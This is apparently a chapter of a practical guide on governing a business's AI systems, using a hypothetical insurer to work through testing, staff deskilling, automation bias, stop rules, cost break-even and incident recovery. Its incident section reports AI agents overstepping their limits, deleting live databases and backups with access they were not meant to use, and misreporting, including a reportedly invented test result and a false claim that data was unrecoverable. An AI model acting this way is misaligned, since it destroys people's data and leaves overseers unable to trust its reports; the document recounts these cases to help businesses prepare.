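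Smaller surveys also suggest a shortage. Advisory Board (2025) describes a survey by the market research firm Black Book Research in which 80% of 182 hospital leaders said vendors' claims about AI were difficult to verify without formal governance. Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that an August 2026 survey of just over two dozen health system leaders still found significant gaps in validation and testing environments.

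Large banks have gaps too, even though regulators have for years asked them to validate their models. Oliver Wyman (2025), a consultancy, heard at an October 2025 meeting of ten British banks and building societies that early work with AI had exposed weaknesses in how these firms list, monitor and validate their models.

### Sharing expertise

Going by the hospital figures, small organisations seem to do better when they can share specialists. Nong, Schulte and colleagues describe a hub in Minnesota that does research and collects resources to help very different health organisations use AI safely (*2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*). A trade association could do something similar for insurers. If ten insurers shared the cost of one full-time tester, each would get about 20 days of the tester's time a year. The tester could also keep a common set of hostile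 messages, question vendors for all ten, and compare results where the contracts allow it.

Each insurer would still have to check that the shared results applied to its own business. An insurer that mostly covers farms, for example, shouldn't rely on a test that used messages from city drivers. The PRA has a similar rule for banks. A bank's subsidiary can rely on its parent's validation of a model only if the parent's standards are good enough, the data and assumptions suit the subsidiary, and the validation is thorough enough for the risk the model poses there.

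Shared tests can also give every member the same blind spot, for instance if nobody thought to include transcribed phone calls. If the shared test messages leaked to the vendor, the test would be spoiled for all ten insurers, so each should keep some private test cases.

### Whether certified suppliers would be enough

Most businesses don't test their electricity supply, and passengers don't inspect the engines before a flight. They rely on certified suppliers, and checking for themselves would be very wasteful. A firm of 20 should treat many uses of AI the same way. If an employee asks a chatbot to tidy up an internal email and reads the result before sending it, the firm doesn't need a test with 600 cases.

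But people can rely on electricity and aircraft for reasons that mostly don't yet apply to AI. A few numbers, such as voltage and frequency, describe what an electricity customer needs, and they are the same for nearly everyone. When the supply fails, the customer notices at once. Regulators must approve an aircraft's design and any major changes to it, and investigators publish the causes of serious accidents so that other airlines can learn from them.

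By contrast, each insurer may define "urgent" differently, and a missed emergency looks like any other message in the routine queue. A provider can change its model without anyone's approval. Current certifications, such as ISO/IEC 42001, set no limit on how many urgent messages a system may miss.

The insurer is also more like an airline than a passenger. An airline buys certified aircraft but still employs pilots and has engineers maintain the fleet, because other people's safety depends on how it operates the aircraft. The insurer's customers are like the passengers, and they cannot check the message sorter.

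Certification doesn't remove the need for in-house AI expertise. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for their use of AI in June 2026. It covers areas such as governance, training, and monitoring whether tools perform safely. Because it certifies the hospital that uses the AI, the hospital would need its own expertise to qualify. Meanwhile, suppliers may have to disclose less. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that a US rule proposed in December 2025 would drop the requirement for AI model cards, which describe how a model works and how well, from one of the certification standards for health software.

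A better certificate could reduce the work considerably. It would cover a narrow task, such as sorting insurance messages, name the version tested, and lapse when the system changed. An independent body would test the whole system on fresh cases and publish failures. The insurer would then mainly have to check that its own messages resembled the test cases and that the error rate was acceptable.

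Even a well-tested product needs some local judgement. Epic's second sepsis model performed as advertised, but hospitals still had to set its alerts at very different levels. Until better certificates exist, a firm that can't spare two hours a week for checking should use AI only where somebody will see a mistake before it does harm.

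## How to keep people able to judge the work

The insurer's claims handlers learned to recognise an emergency by reading thousands of messages. Once an AI system does the sorting, they get much less practice, and new handlers may get none. But someone still has to label the test messages, notice when the system gets worse, and sort by hand when it is off.

Checking a judgement usually takes the same skill as making it. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked experts to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most experts began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's.

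### Doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that experts can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

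The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 95% interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer growths, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not fall significantly,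 which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
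| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the AI was statistically significant. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. They also had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. That would only partly reassure the insurer, because if its system fails one morning, its clerks, like the Polish doctors, will have been using AI until very recently.

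### Learning a job with AI's help

Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers, most of them junior, had to write two short programs using a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the right code on request. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on finding errors in code, which is the skill people most need for checking an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

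The engineers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged under 40%, while those who used it to understand the code averaged 65% or more. But each pattern of use involved only two to seven people, who chose it themselves. The trial also did not test what anyone remembered months later.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in much larger trials. In one, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then the researchers took it away. On the last three problems, the AI group got 57% right and the others 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly early on, and the AI had helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. A second trial, with 585 people in the final analysis, avoided this problem and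 found a smaller gap, with the AI group at 71% and the others at 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students studied an unfamiliar subject and wrote an essay, and some were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, and they were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading. Students who used AI to explain ideas kept their gains, but those who had it write for them lost their advantage in essay quality when they no longer had AI.

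These experiments lasted minutes or days, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results don't establish lasting skill loss. It also cites a working paper on a non-randomised study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that using AI raised their homework scores but lowered their exam scores.

A manager can't judge a trainee's skill from work done with AI or from the trainee's own assessment. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. People who had used AI also rated their unaided work more highly than the control group rated theirs, although it wasn't reliably better.

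### Automation bias

Even a skilled reviewer may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may act on a machine's bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

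When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the right mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label made the error 22% larger. When the mark was too high, the label made no clear difference. Each teacher saw only one case, without the time pressure of real work. But teachers only partly corrected obvious errors, whether they thought a colleague or an AI had made them.

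The insurer's reviewers do work closer to the task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They accepted more wrong figures when correcting one meant extra work. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The insurer should therefore let a clerk change a label with one click and no written justification.

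People can also trust machines too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both members of the public and people at the US Military Academy rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But the experiment didn't test whether people overlook what a machine fails to flag, which is the insurer's main worry.

### What a reviewer adds

Having a person check the output may not catch the system's mistakes, even if a business's risk assessment treats it as sufficient. At the insurer, a clerk skims about 1,900 messages that the system marked routine every afternoon. If the system misses 1% of urgent messages, only about one of those 1,900 is an emergency. Reading each one for a minute would take about 32 hours.

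People often miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The insurer's emergencies are about 20 times rarer than that 1%. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes a warning that bank staff tune out when they check a system day after day and find nothing wrong.

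The system misses about 365 emergencies a year. Of these, 73 go unnoticed if the clerk catches 80%, and about 330 if the clerk catches only 10%. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* argues that an organisation should have evidence that its reviewers catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions.

### Countermeasures and their evidence

No remedy has strong evidence yet. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

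**Regular work without the AI.** Aviation has the longest experience of keeping people in practice at work that is usually automated. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration told airlines that errors in manual flying had increased and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Since 2019, airline pilots have also had to practise certain manual tasks in a simulator, such as flying without reliable airspeed readings.

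These rules are a sensible model, but they don't show how much practice is enough. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The insurer's clerks should therefore practise on difficult messages as well as obvious ones.

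*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people are less likely to follow an AI's mistakes if they have to decide before seeing its answer. This is probably the best-supported remedy for automation bias, but it saves no labour, so it is practical only for a sample of the work.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a cheaper method on 72 doctors, who assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. In three cases, the advice contained a serious planted error. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on scores from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The insurer could similarly show a warning when another provider's model disagrees with a label.

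**Planted errors.** Many airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and record whether the screener notices. This measures the catch rate and makes targets less rare, which should help screeners spot them, according to Wolfe's experiment. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

**Rotation.** In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. That supports short reviewing shifts. There is much less evidence that moving staff between jobs preserves their skills, though it does give more people some practice.

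**Training posts.** The learning experiments suggest that beginners should try a task before asking an AI about it, and then use the AI for explanations. Firms should also test beginners without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) studied 10,419 competitive programmers and found patterns consistent with AI-free qualifying rounds selecting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute. A firm that no longer needs junior clerks for routine sorting may still need to employ a few so that it has experienced clerks later.

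### A schedule for the insurer

Suppose the insurer keeps six clerks who can sort messages. The figures below are illustrative, and the insurer should adjust them once it has its own results.

| Measure | Illustrative amount |
| --- | --- |
| Manual sorting | Four hours a month for each clerk |
| Review of the routine queue | Three hours a day, in half-hour turns |
| Planted errors | 20 a week |
| Lowest acceptable catch rate | 70% over four weeks, or 56 of 80 planted errors |
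| Training for a new clerk | Four weeks of sorting by hand, then a test without AI on 200 past urgent messages, with no more than ten missed |

The clerks would do their manual sorting on live messages, before seeing the system's labels. If either the clerk or the system marked a message urgent, the insurer would treat it as urgent, so no customer would be worse off. Together the clerks would sort about 1,440 messages a month, including about 72 urgent ones. They should then discuss the messages that they and the system sorted differently.

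To plant errors, the insurer can take real urgent messages that the system or a clerk once missed, change the names and details, and put them in the routine queue. The clerks should know that some messages are planted, but not which. When a clerk catches one, the software should show that it was a test before anybody sends a plumber. The insurer should also count false alarms, since a clerk could catch every planted error by marking everything urgent.

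The lowest acceptable catch rate depends on how many missed emergencies the insurer can accept:

minimum catch rate = 1 − (unnoticed emergencies the insurer can accept ÷ emergencies the system misses)

If the head of risk approved the system on the understanding that no more than 110 emergencies a year would go unnoticed, the clerks have to catch at least 1 − 110/365, or about 70%, of the emergencies the system misses. If the insurer accepted the vendor's update, which would miss about 970 emergencies a year, the clerks would have to catch 89%.

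One week's result is too uncertain to act on, because 16 catches out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. Over four weeks, a team with a true rate of 80% would catch fewer than 56 of 80 about 1% of the time, and a team with a true rate of 60% would catch 56 or more only about 4% of the time.

If the team falls below the minimum, the insurer should stop counting human review as a safeguard when it assesses the system. It could then give the clerks more time, since three hours allows less than six seconds a message, or have a second model pick out the few hundred most doubtful messages for them to read properly. The insurer should test the second model on the same planted errors. If that model catches far more than the clerks do, it should probably do most of the checking.

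The schedule would take roughly 120 hours a month, including preparing the planted errors. Sorting everything by hand would take about 1,000, so the insurer would still save most of the labour.

### Skills a business can let go

Keeping every skill would be wasteful, because practice takes time that staff could spend helping customers. Few clerks can still do long division quickly, and their employers are no worse off. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people working with AI are often more capable than before, and that the record of earlier technologies is substantial evidence against widespread skill loss.

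A skill is probably worth keeping if the business would need it to run the fallback, check the AI, or recover from a failure. The insurer's clerks need to be able to sort messages by hand when the system is off, and to recognise an emergency in a rambling complaint so they can check the system's labels. After a failure, someone has to work out which customers the system overlooked and whom to call first. But if the software also fills in department codes and drafts acknowledgements, the clerks can safely forget the codes and the standard wording, as long as someone keeps a written copy.

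The test doesn't require everyone to keep every skill. The insurer may need only two or three clerks who can sort quickly by hand if it later has a second model ready to take over. Those clerks would still need enough practice to label the messages used to test both models.

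## When to stop a system, and how to bring it back

The insurer's clerks have kept enough skill to sort messages by hand, so the insurer can switch off its AI. The insurer still needs to know when to do that and what has to happen before it turns the AI back on.

### Choices short of a full stop

A business usually has at least four alternatives to switching a system off. If it doesn't see them, it will probably wait too long to act, because switching off is expensive and embarrassing.

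| Choice | What it could mean for the insurer | When it fits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower tasks | Clerks sort every message that mentions water, and the AI sorts the rest | Most of the errors involve one kind of case | The rule that picks out those cases will miss some |
| Human approval | A clerk confirms each decision before it takes effect | Decisions are few and serious | People start to approve without reading |
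| Reduced permissions | An agent can read claims and draft replies, but can't send, pay or delete | The danger lies in what the system can do | No help with a system that only attaches labels |
| Earlier version | The vendor restores the model and instructions that passed the last test | The trouble began with an update | The provider may have retired the old model |
| Full stop | Clerks sort everything | Nobody knows how far the fault extends, or people could get hurt | Clerks are slower and make mistakes too |

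Having a clerk approve every label would save the insurer almost no work, because properly checking 2,000 labels a day would take about as long as sorting the messages by hand. Human approval suits an agent that proposes a few payments a day much better. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other security agencies released guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that it recommends human approval wherever mistakes would be serious, for example before an agent deletes critical records. The guidance also tells organisations to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

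### The break-even point

Suppose a missed urgent message costs the insurer £2,000 on average, in extra damage, compensation and lost customers. The clerks used to miss 3% of urgent messages, but regular practice has brought that down to 2%. Sorting 2,000 messages by hand takes about 33 hours, which costs £1,000 at £30 an hour. With 100 urgent messages a day, the full cost of manual sorting is

100 × 2% × £2,000 + £1,000 = £5,000 a day

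The AI costs only a few pounds a day to run, so nearly all of its cost comes from the emergencies it misses. If it misses a share m of urgent messages, that cost is 100 × m × £2,000, or £200,000 × m. This reaches £5,000 when m is 2.5%. Above that rate, the insurer would be better off sorting by hand. The general formula is

break-even miss rate = manual miss rate + extra daily cost of manual work ÷ (urgent cases a day × cost of a miss)

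For the insurer, that is 2% plus 0.5%, or 2.5%, so the clerks' miss rate matters most. If they still missed 3%, the break-even rate would be 3.5%. The cost of a miss matters less unless it is low. At £10,000 a miss, the break-even rate falls to 2.1%, and at £500 it rises to 4%.

The calculation leaves out the clerks who skim the routine queue every afternoon. If they caught 70% of the missed emergencies in time to prevent any loss, the AI would be worth keeping at any miss rate below about 8%. But a burst pipe may have done most of its damage by the afternoon, so the insurer shouldn't rely on the higher figure.

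### A close case

Suppose the insurer has installed the vendor's update, which missed 16 of 600 urgent messages in the paired test. That is 2.7%, just above the break-even rate, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 4.3%. The AI's errors could therefore be costing as little as about £3,000 a day, which is much less than manual sorting costs, or as much as about £8,600, which is much more.

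More testing might not settle the matter. If the insurer tested four times as many messages and the system missed the same share, the interval for the miss rate would still run from about 2.1% to 3.4%. But when the true rate is this close to break-even, the choice makes little difference to the average cost, so the insurer should decide on other grounds. At a miss rate of 2.7%, for example, keeping the AI costs about £330 a day more than sorting by hand.

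One is severity, which somebody should judge by reading the 16 messages. If they are mostly about slow leaks, £2,000 a miss may be too high. If two came from people trapped in cars, the average is the wrong measure, and clerks should immediately take over every message that mentions a person in danger.

Whether the harm can be undone also matters. The insurer can pay for a new ceiling, but it can't undo a death. It can reverse a decision to stop the system at any time, and if the true rate is 1.5%, a needless stop costs about £2,000 a day.

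The insurer should also ask what it would learn by waiting. A day's delay is reasonable if the analyst can test another 1,800 messages by tomorrow evening, but not if the only new evidence will be complaints that arrive over the next two months. The insurer shouldn't wait for a result that wouldn't change its decision.

In this case, the insurer may have a better choice than either the new version or the clerks. The old version missed 1%, which costs about £2,000 a day, so the insurer should go back to it if the provider still offers it. If not, it could narrow the task. Suppose ten of the 16 misses were about water damage, and 300 messages a day mention water, 30 of them urgent. Clerks could read those in five hours, for £150, and would miss 0.6 urgent messages a day, at a cost of £1,200. The AI would miss about one of the others, at a cost of £2,000. The total is £3,350 a day, well below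 the cost of using only the AI or only the clerks. (The insurer should confirm the pattern on new messages, because 16 misses are not many.)

### Stop rules

When a system starts to fail, people usually have reasons to wait. A claims director has promised savings, the vendor expects a fix by Friday, or the latest figures could still be bad luck. A stop rule is a condition, written down in advance, that requires the business to switch off or restrict a system. A workable rule names a measurement, a threshold, an action and a person responsible. "Stop if performance becomes unacceptable" is too vague to work because people can argue about what "unacceptable" means.

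| Condition | Immediate action | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system misses 11 or more of 500 known urgent messages | Return to the last approved version, or to clerks if it is no longer available | The clerk on duty |
| The system marks nothing urgent for two hours during the day | Clerks sort everything | The clerk on duty |
| The system misses a message about a trapped or injured person | Clerks read every message that mentions danger to people | The clerk on duty, who also phones the head of risk |
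| The vendor or the provider changes something without notice | Run the short regression test, and hand over to clerks if it fails | The analyst |
| An agent changes or deletes a record it had no reason to touch | Revoke its credentials | Any employee who notices |

The two-hour rule should almost never cause a false alarm. If most urgent messages arrive during the day, the insurer would expect about 16 in two hours.

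The insurer should let whoever is on duty at night, even a junior employee, stop the system without waking a manager, but require the head of risk to approve a restart. If the system marked everything routine, the insurer would lose about £200,000 a day, while stopping a system that is working properly would cost about £3,000 a day extra. The insurer should also promise not to blame anyone for a false alarm, since a clerk who expects a reprimand will wait until morning.

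The fallback also has to work at night. If 200 messages arrive between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., one clerk can read them in about three and a half hours, so a clerk on call at home may be enough.

The insurer must be able to stop the system without the agreement of the vendor or the provider. Either could be closed for the night, lose money while the system is off, or sincerely believe that nothing is wrong. Even a willing provider may be slow. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. The insurer should put the switch in its own mail system, as a rule that sends messages to the clerks' inbox instead of to the vendor, because a button on the vendor's website might not work when the vendor's systems fail. The contract should also let the insurer suspend the service at any time, especially since the law sometimes requires a business to do so.

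In its agentic AI standard, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to make similar preparations, including kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. The insurer should practise using its switch about twice a year, on a quiet morning, and time how long it takes for clerks to start reading the messages.

### Known cases in the live system

To apply the first stop rule, the insurer sends 50 messages it knows are urgent through the live system each day, mixed in with real ones, so it can count the misses the same day. After ten days it has 500 results. The separate errors planted in the routine queue test the clerks.

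If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the system misses at least 11 of 500 is

1 − the sum, for k from 0 to 10, of C(500, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(500 − k)

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from 500.

| True miss rate | Expected misses in 500 | Chance that the rule stops the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5 | 1.3% |
| 2% | 10 | 42% |
| 2.7% (16 in 600) | 13 | 78% |
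| 5% | 25 | Over 99.9% |

A healthy system with a 1% miss rate would therefore cause a false alarm about once every two years. A lower threshold of nine misses would catch about 92% of increases in the miss rate to 2.7%, but there would be a false alarm about every five months. If the insurer counts the misses in the last 500 results every day, instead of starting a new count every ten days, it will notice declines sooner but have more false alarms.

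The insurer should stop at the eleventh miss, without waiting for the remaining cases. The rule is still slow, and a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2.7% costs about £3,300 a day, or £33,000 over ten days. With 100 known cases a day, the insurer could stop at 18 misses in 1,000. That would catch about 97% of such rises in the same ten days, with roughly the same rate of false alarms.

The extra messages cost almost nothing to process, but someone has to find and confirm them. As with the acceptance test, staff should use repair and rescue records, so that the messages include emergencies the system missed. Staff should also keep replacing old messages with new ones, because a stable system will tend to miss the same few each time.

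Staff should change the names and addresses, and the software should remove the known cases before anyone acts on the labels.

### How to stop an agent

The insurer can turn off a message sorter with one change to its mail system. An agent that opens claims and books plumbers is harder to stop because it may have logins to several systems, queued jobs and a half-finished action.

1. Revoke its credentials in the services it uses. AI Investigations, whose checklist for the first hours of an incident dates from June 2026, puts this before stopping the program itself. An agent without working passwords can do little harm even if a copy of it is still running. Reco, a security company, warns that some sessions can survive an incomplete revocation, so someone should check that the agent's old login no longer works.
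2. Halt queued and scheduled tasks, including any the agent has handed to other agents.
3. Preserve the evidence. The checklist advises suspending the program instead of killing it, which would erase its memory, and copying the shortest-lived records first. It also advises against asking the agent yet why it acted as it did, because the answer could contaminate the record and people's own memories.
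4. Check every action that was under way.

The last step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the insurer stopped the agent after it requested a visit from the plumbing company but before the company replied. Two plumbers may turn up if a clerk sends the request again, and none may come if the clerk assumes the first request went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts blind retries, such as resending the request, with reconciliation, which means treating the action as uncertain until the other service's records show what happened. Here, the clerk should phone the plumbing company to check whether it has the request.

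Restoring the agent from a saved state carries the same risk. The agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect if the saved state doesn't record them. It may also word a repeated request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as new.

Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) argues that stopping an agent takes minutes, while finding out what it did takes much longer and depends on preparation. Standard incident plans also assume an attacker, and often there isn't one. The US standards institute NIST revised its general guide to cybersecurity incidents in 2025, and Nelson's May presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), discusses how the guide might cover AI. For now, a business will mostly have to write the AI part of its incident plan itself.

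### Three agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent had also reportedly made up test results. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones.

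In a second case, a chain of small mistakes ended in a deletion. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes the loss of the DataTalks.Club course platform on 26 February 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure.

- At about 10 pm, Terraform began to create duplicates of existing systems, because its record of what existed was on Grigorev's old computer.
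- At about 11 pm, while cleaning up the duplicates, the agent loaded the old record and ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it. Two and a half years of coursework disappeared, along with the automatic backups.
- Around midnight, Grigorev paid for faster support from Amazon, which hosted the platform.
- At about 12.30 am, Amazon found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see.
- At about 10 pm the next day, the platform came back, including 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

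Grigorev accepts the blame. Claude had recommended keeping the new website's infrastructure separate, but Grigorev wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev had also never fully tested restoring the backups. The platform now has backups that Terraform doesn't control, and a program restores one every night to check that it works. Grigorev now runs every destructive command personally.

The third case harmed many people who had no part in it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with a password in a test environment. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and found an access token in an unrelated file. It assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, but nine seconds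 later the live database and its backups were gone.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, alerted the hosting company, Railway, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

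The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited, and that Railway did not warn that a token made for managing web addresses could also delete data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Deletions requested by software used to take effect immediately, while those made on Railway's website could be undone within 48 hours. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo either kind.

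All three victims got their data back, but the last two depended on copies they didn't know existed. Other Railway customers have been less lucky. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), Railway staff told a customer who had deleted a volume the same way on 13 April that the deletion was permanent. When another customer asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received, staff replied that the cases were very different, because that customer had deleted data inside the database and left the volume in place (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

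Similar cases have continued. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when it was supposed to renumber pages. The professor recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). In October, an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, and the backup failed, so the producers had to edit it again from the raw footage (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

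Such reports don't show how often agents delete live data, because uneventful days go unreported. But they suggest two inexpensive checks. The insurer should find out whether its agent's login can delete the backups, and it should restore a backup at least once before it needs to. It also shouldn't rely on the agent to say whether lost data can be recovered.

### Recovery in order

Suppose the insurer's stop rule takes effect ten days after the insurer installed the faulty update. In that time about 1,000 urgent messages arrived, and the system missed about 27 of them.

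1. Contain the problem. Clerks take over new messages, and the analyst saves the logs and the version details before anyone changes anything.
2. Find the affected outputs. The 27 emergencies are somewhere among about 19,000 messages marked routine, which would take more than 300 hours to read. Clerks should start with the most recent, because those customers may still need help. If the old version is still available, the analyst can run all the messages through it for about $40. Judging by the paired test, it would find about 23 of the 27, and clerks would need up to 16 hours to read its false alarms.
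3. Correct the decisions and tell the people harmed. Staff should phone the customers, send help where it is still useful, explain what happened and arrange compensation.
4. Restore any lost or altered data. Staff should first save whatever people have entered since the backup, or restoring it will cause a second loss.
5. Find the cause.
6. Retest the whole system, including the messages it missed.
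7. Return in stages, against criteria written before the retest.

The second step should include anything the business made from the faulty outputs. For example, if the insurer used ten days of bad labels to train its small backup sorting program, it has to correct that program too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that when agents learn from their own work, removing the original fault may leave its effects elsewhere in the system. It also recommends isolating and recording faulty material before deleting it, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

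The people harmed may not be the business's own customers. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that made unapproved changes to an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. The assistant removed another member from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Someone harmed this way may never find out why, so the business that ran the agent has to look for them.

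Restoring data takes care. At PocketOS, for example, the newest customers were missing from the old backup, but the payment company was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to sort out.

Finding the cause can turn into an argument about blame. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal Amazon document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems allowed to spread. The Swedish broadcaster similarly blamed "the human factor". Both explanations could be true but incomplete. For instance, a person may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may also have misused it. The insurer should keep asking what would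 have prevented the harm, and expect more than one answer.

Software can do some of the recovery work. *AIR* (2026) builds steps into the agent's operation to detect and contain incidents, recover from them and prevent repeats. This could save valuable minutes, but people should still confirm the result, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether its damage could be undone.

### When only the provider knows the cause

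If the insurer's instructions, its messages and the vendor's software are all unchanged, but the system still misses more emergencies than before, the cause is probably inside the provider's service, where the insurer can't look. When faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025, customers could see the bad answers but had no way to find out why.

The insurer should have the vendor send the provider the times and version numbers of the failures, plus a few examples with customers' details removed. The insurer should also ask what changed, when the fault began and ended, and how the provider knows the fault is fixed. It can then compare the reply with its own records. If the provider blames a server that was faulty from Tuesday to Thursday but the extra misses began on Sunday, the explanation is incomplete.

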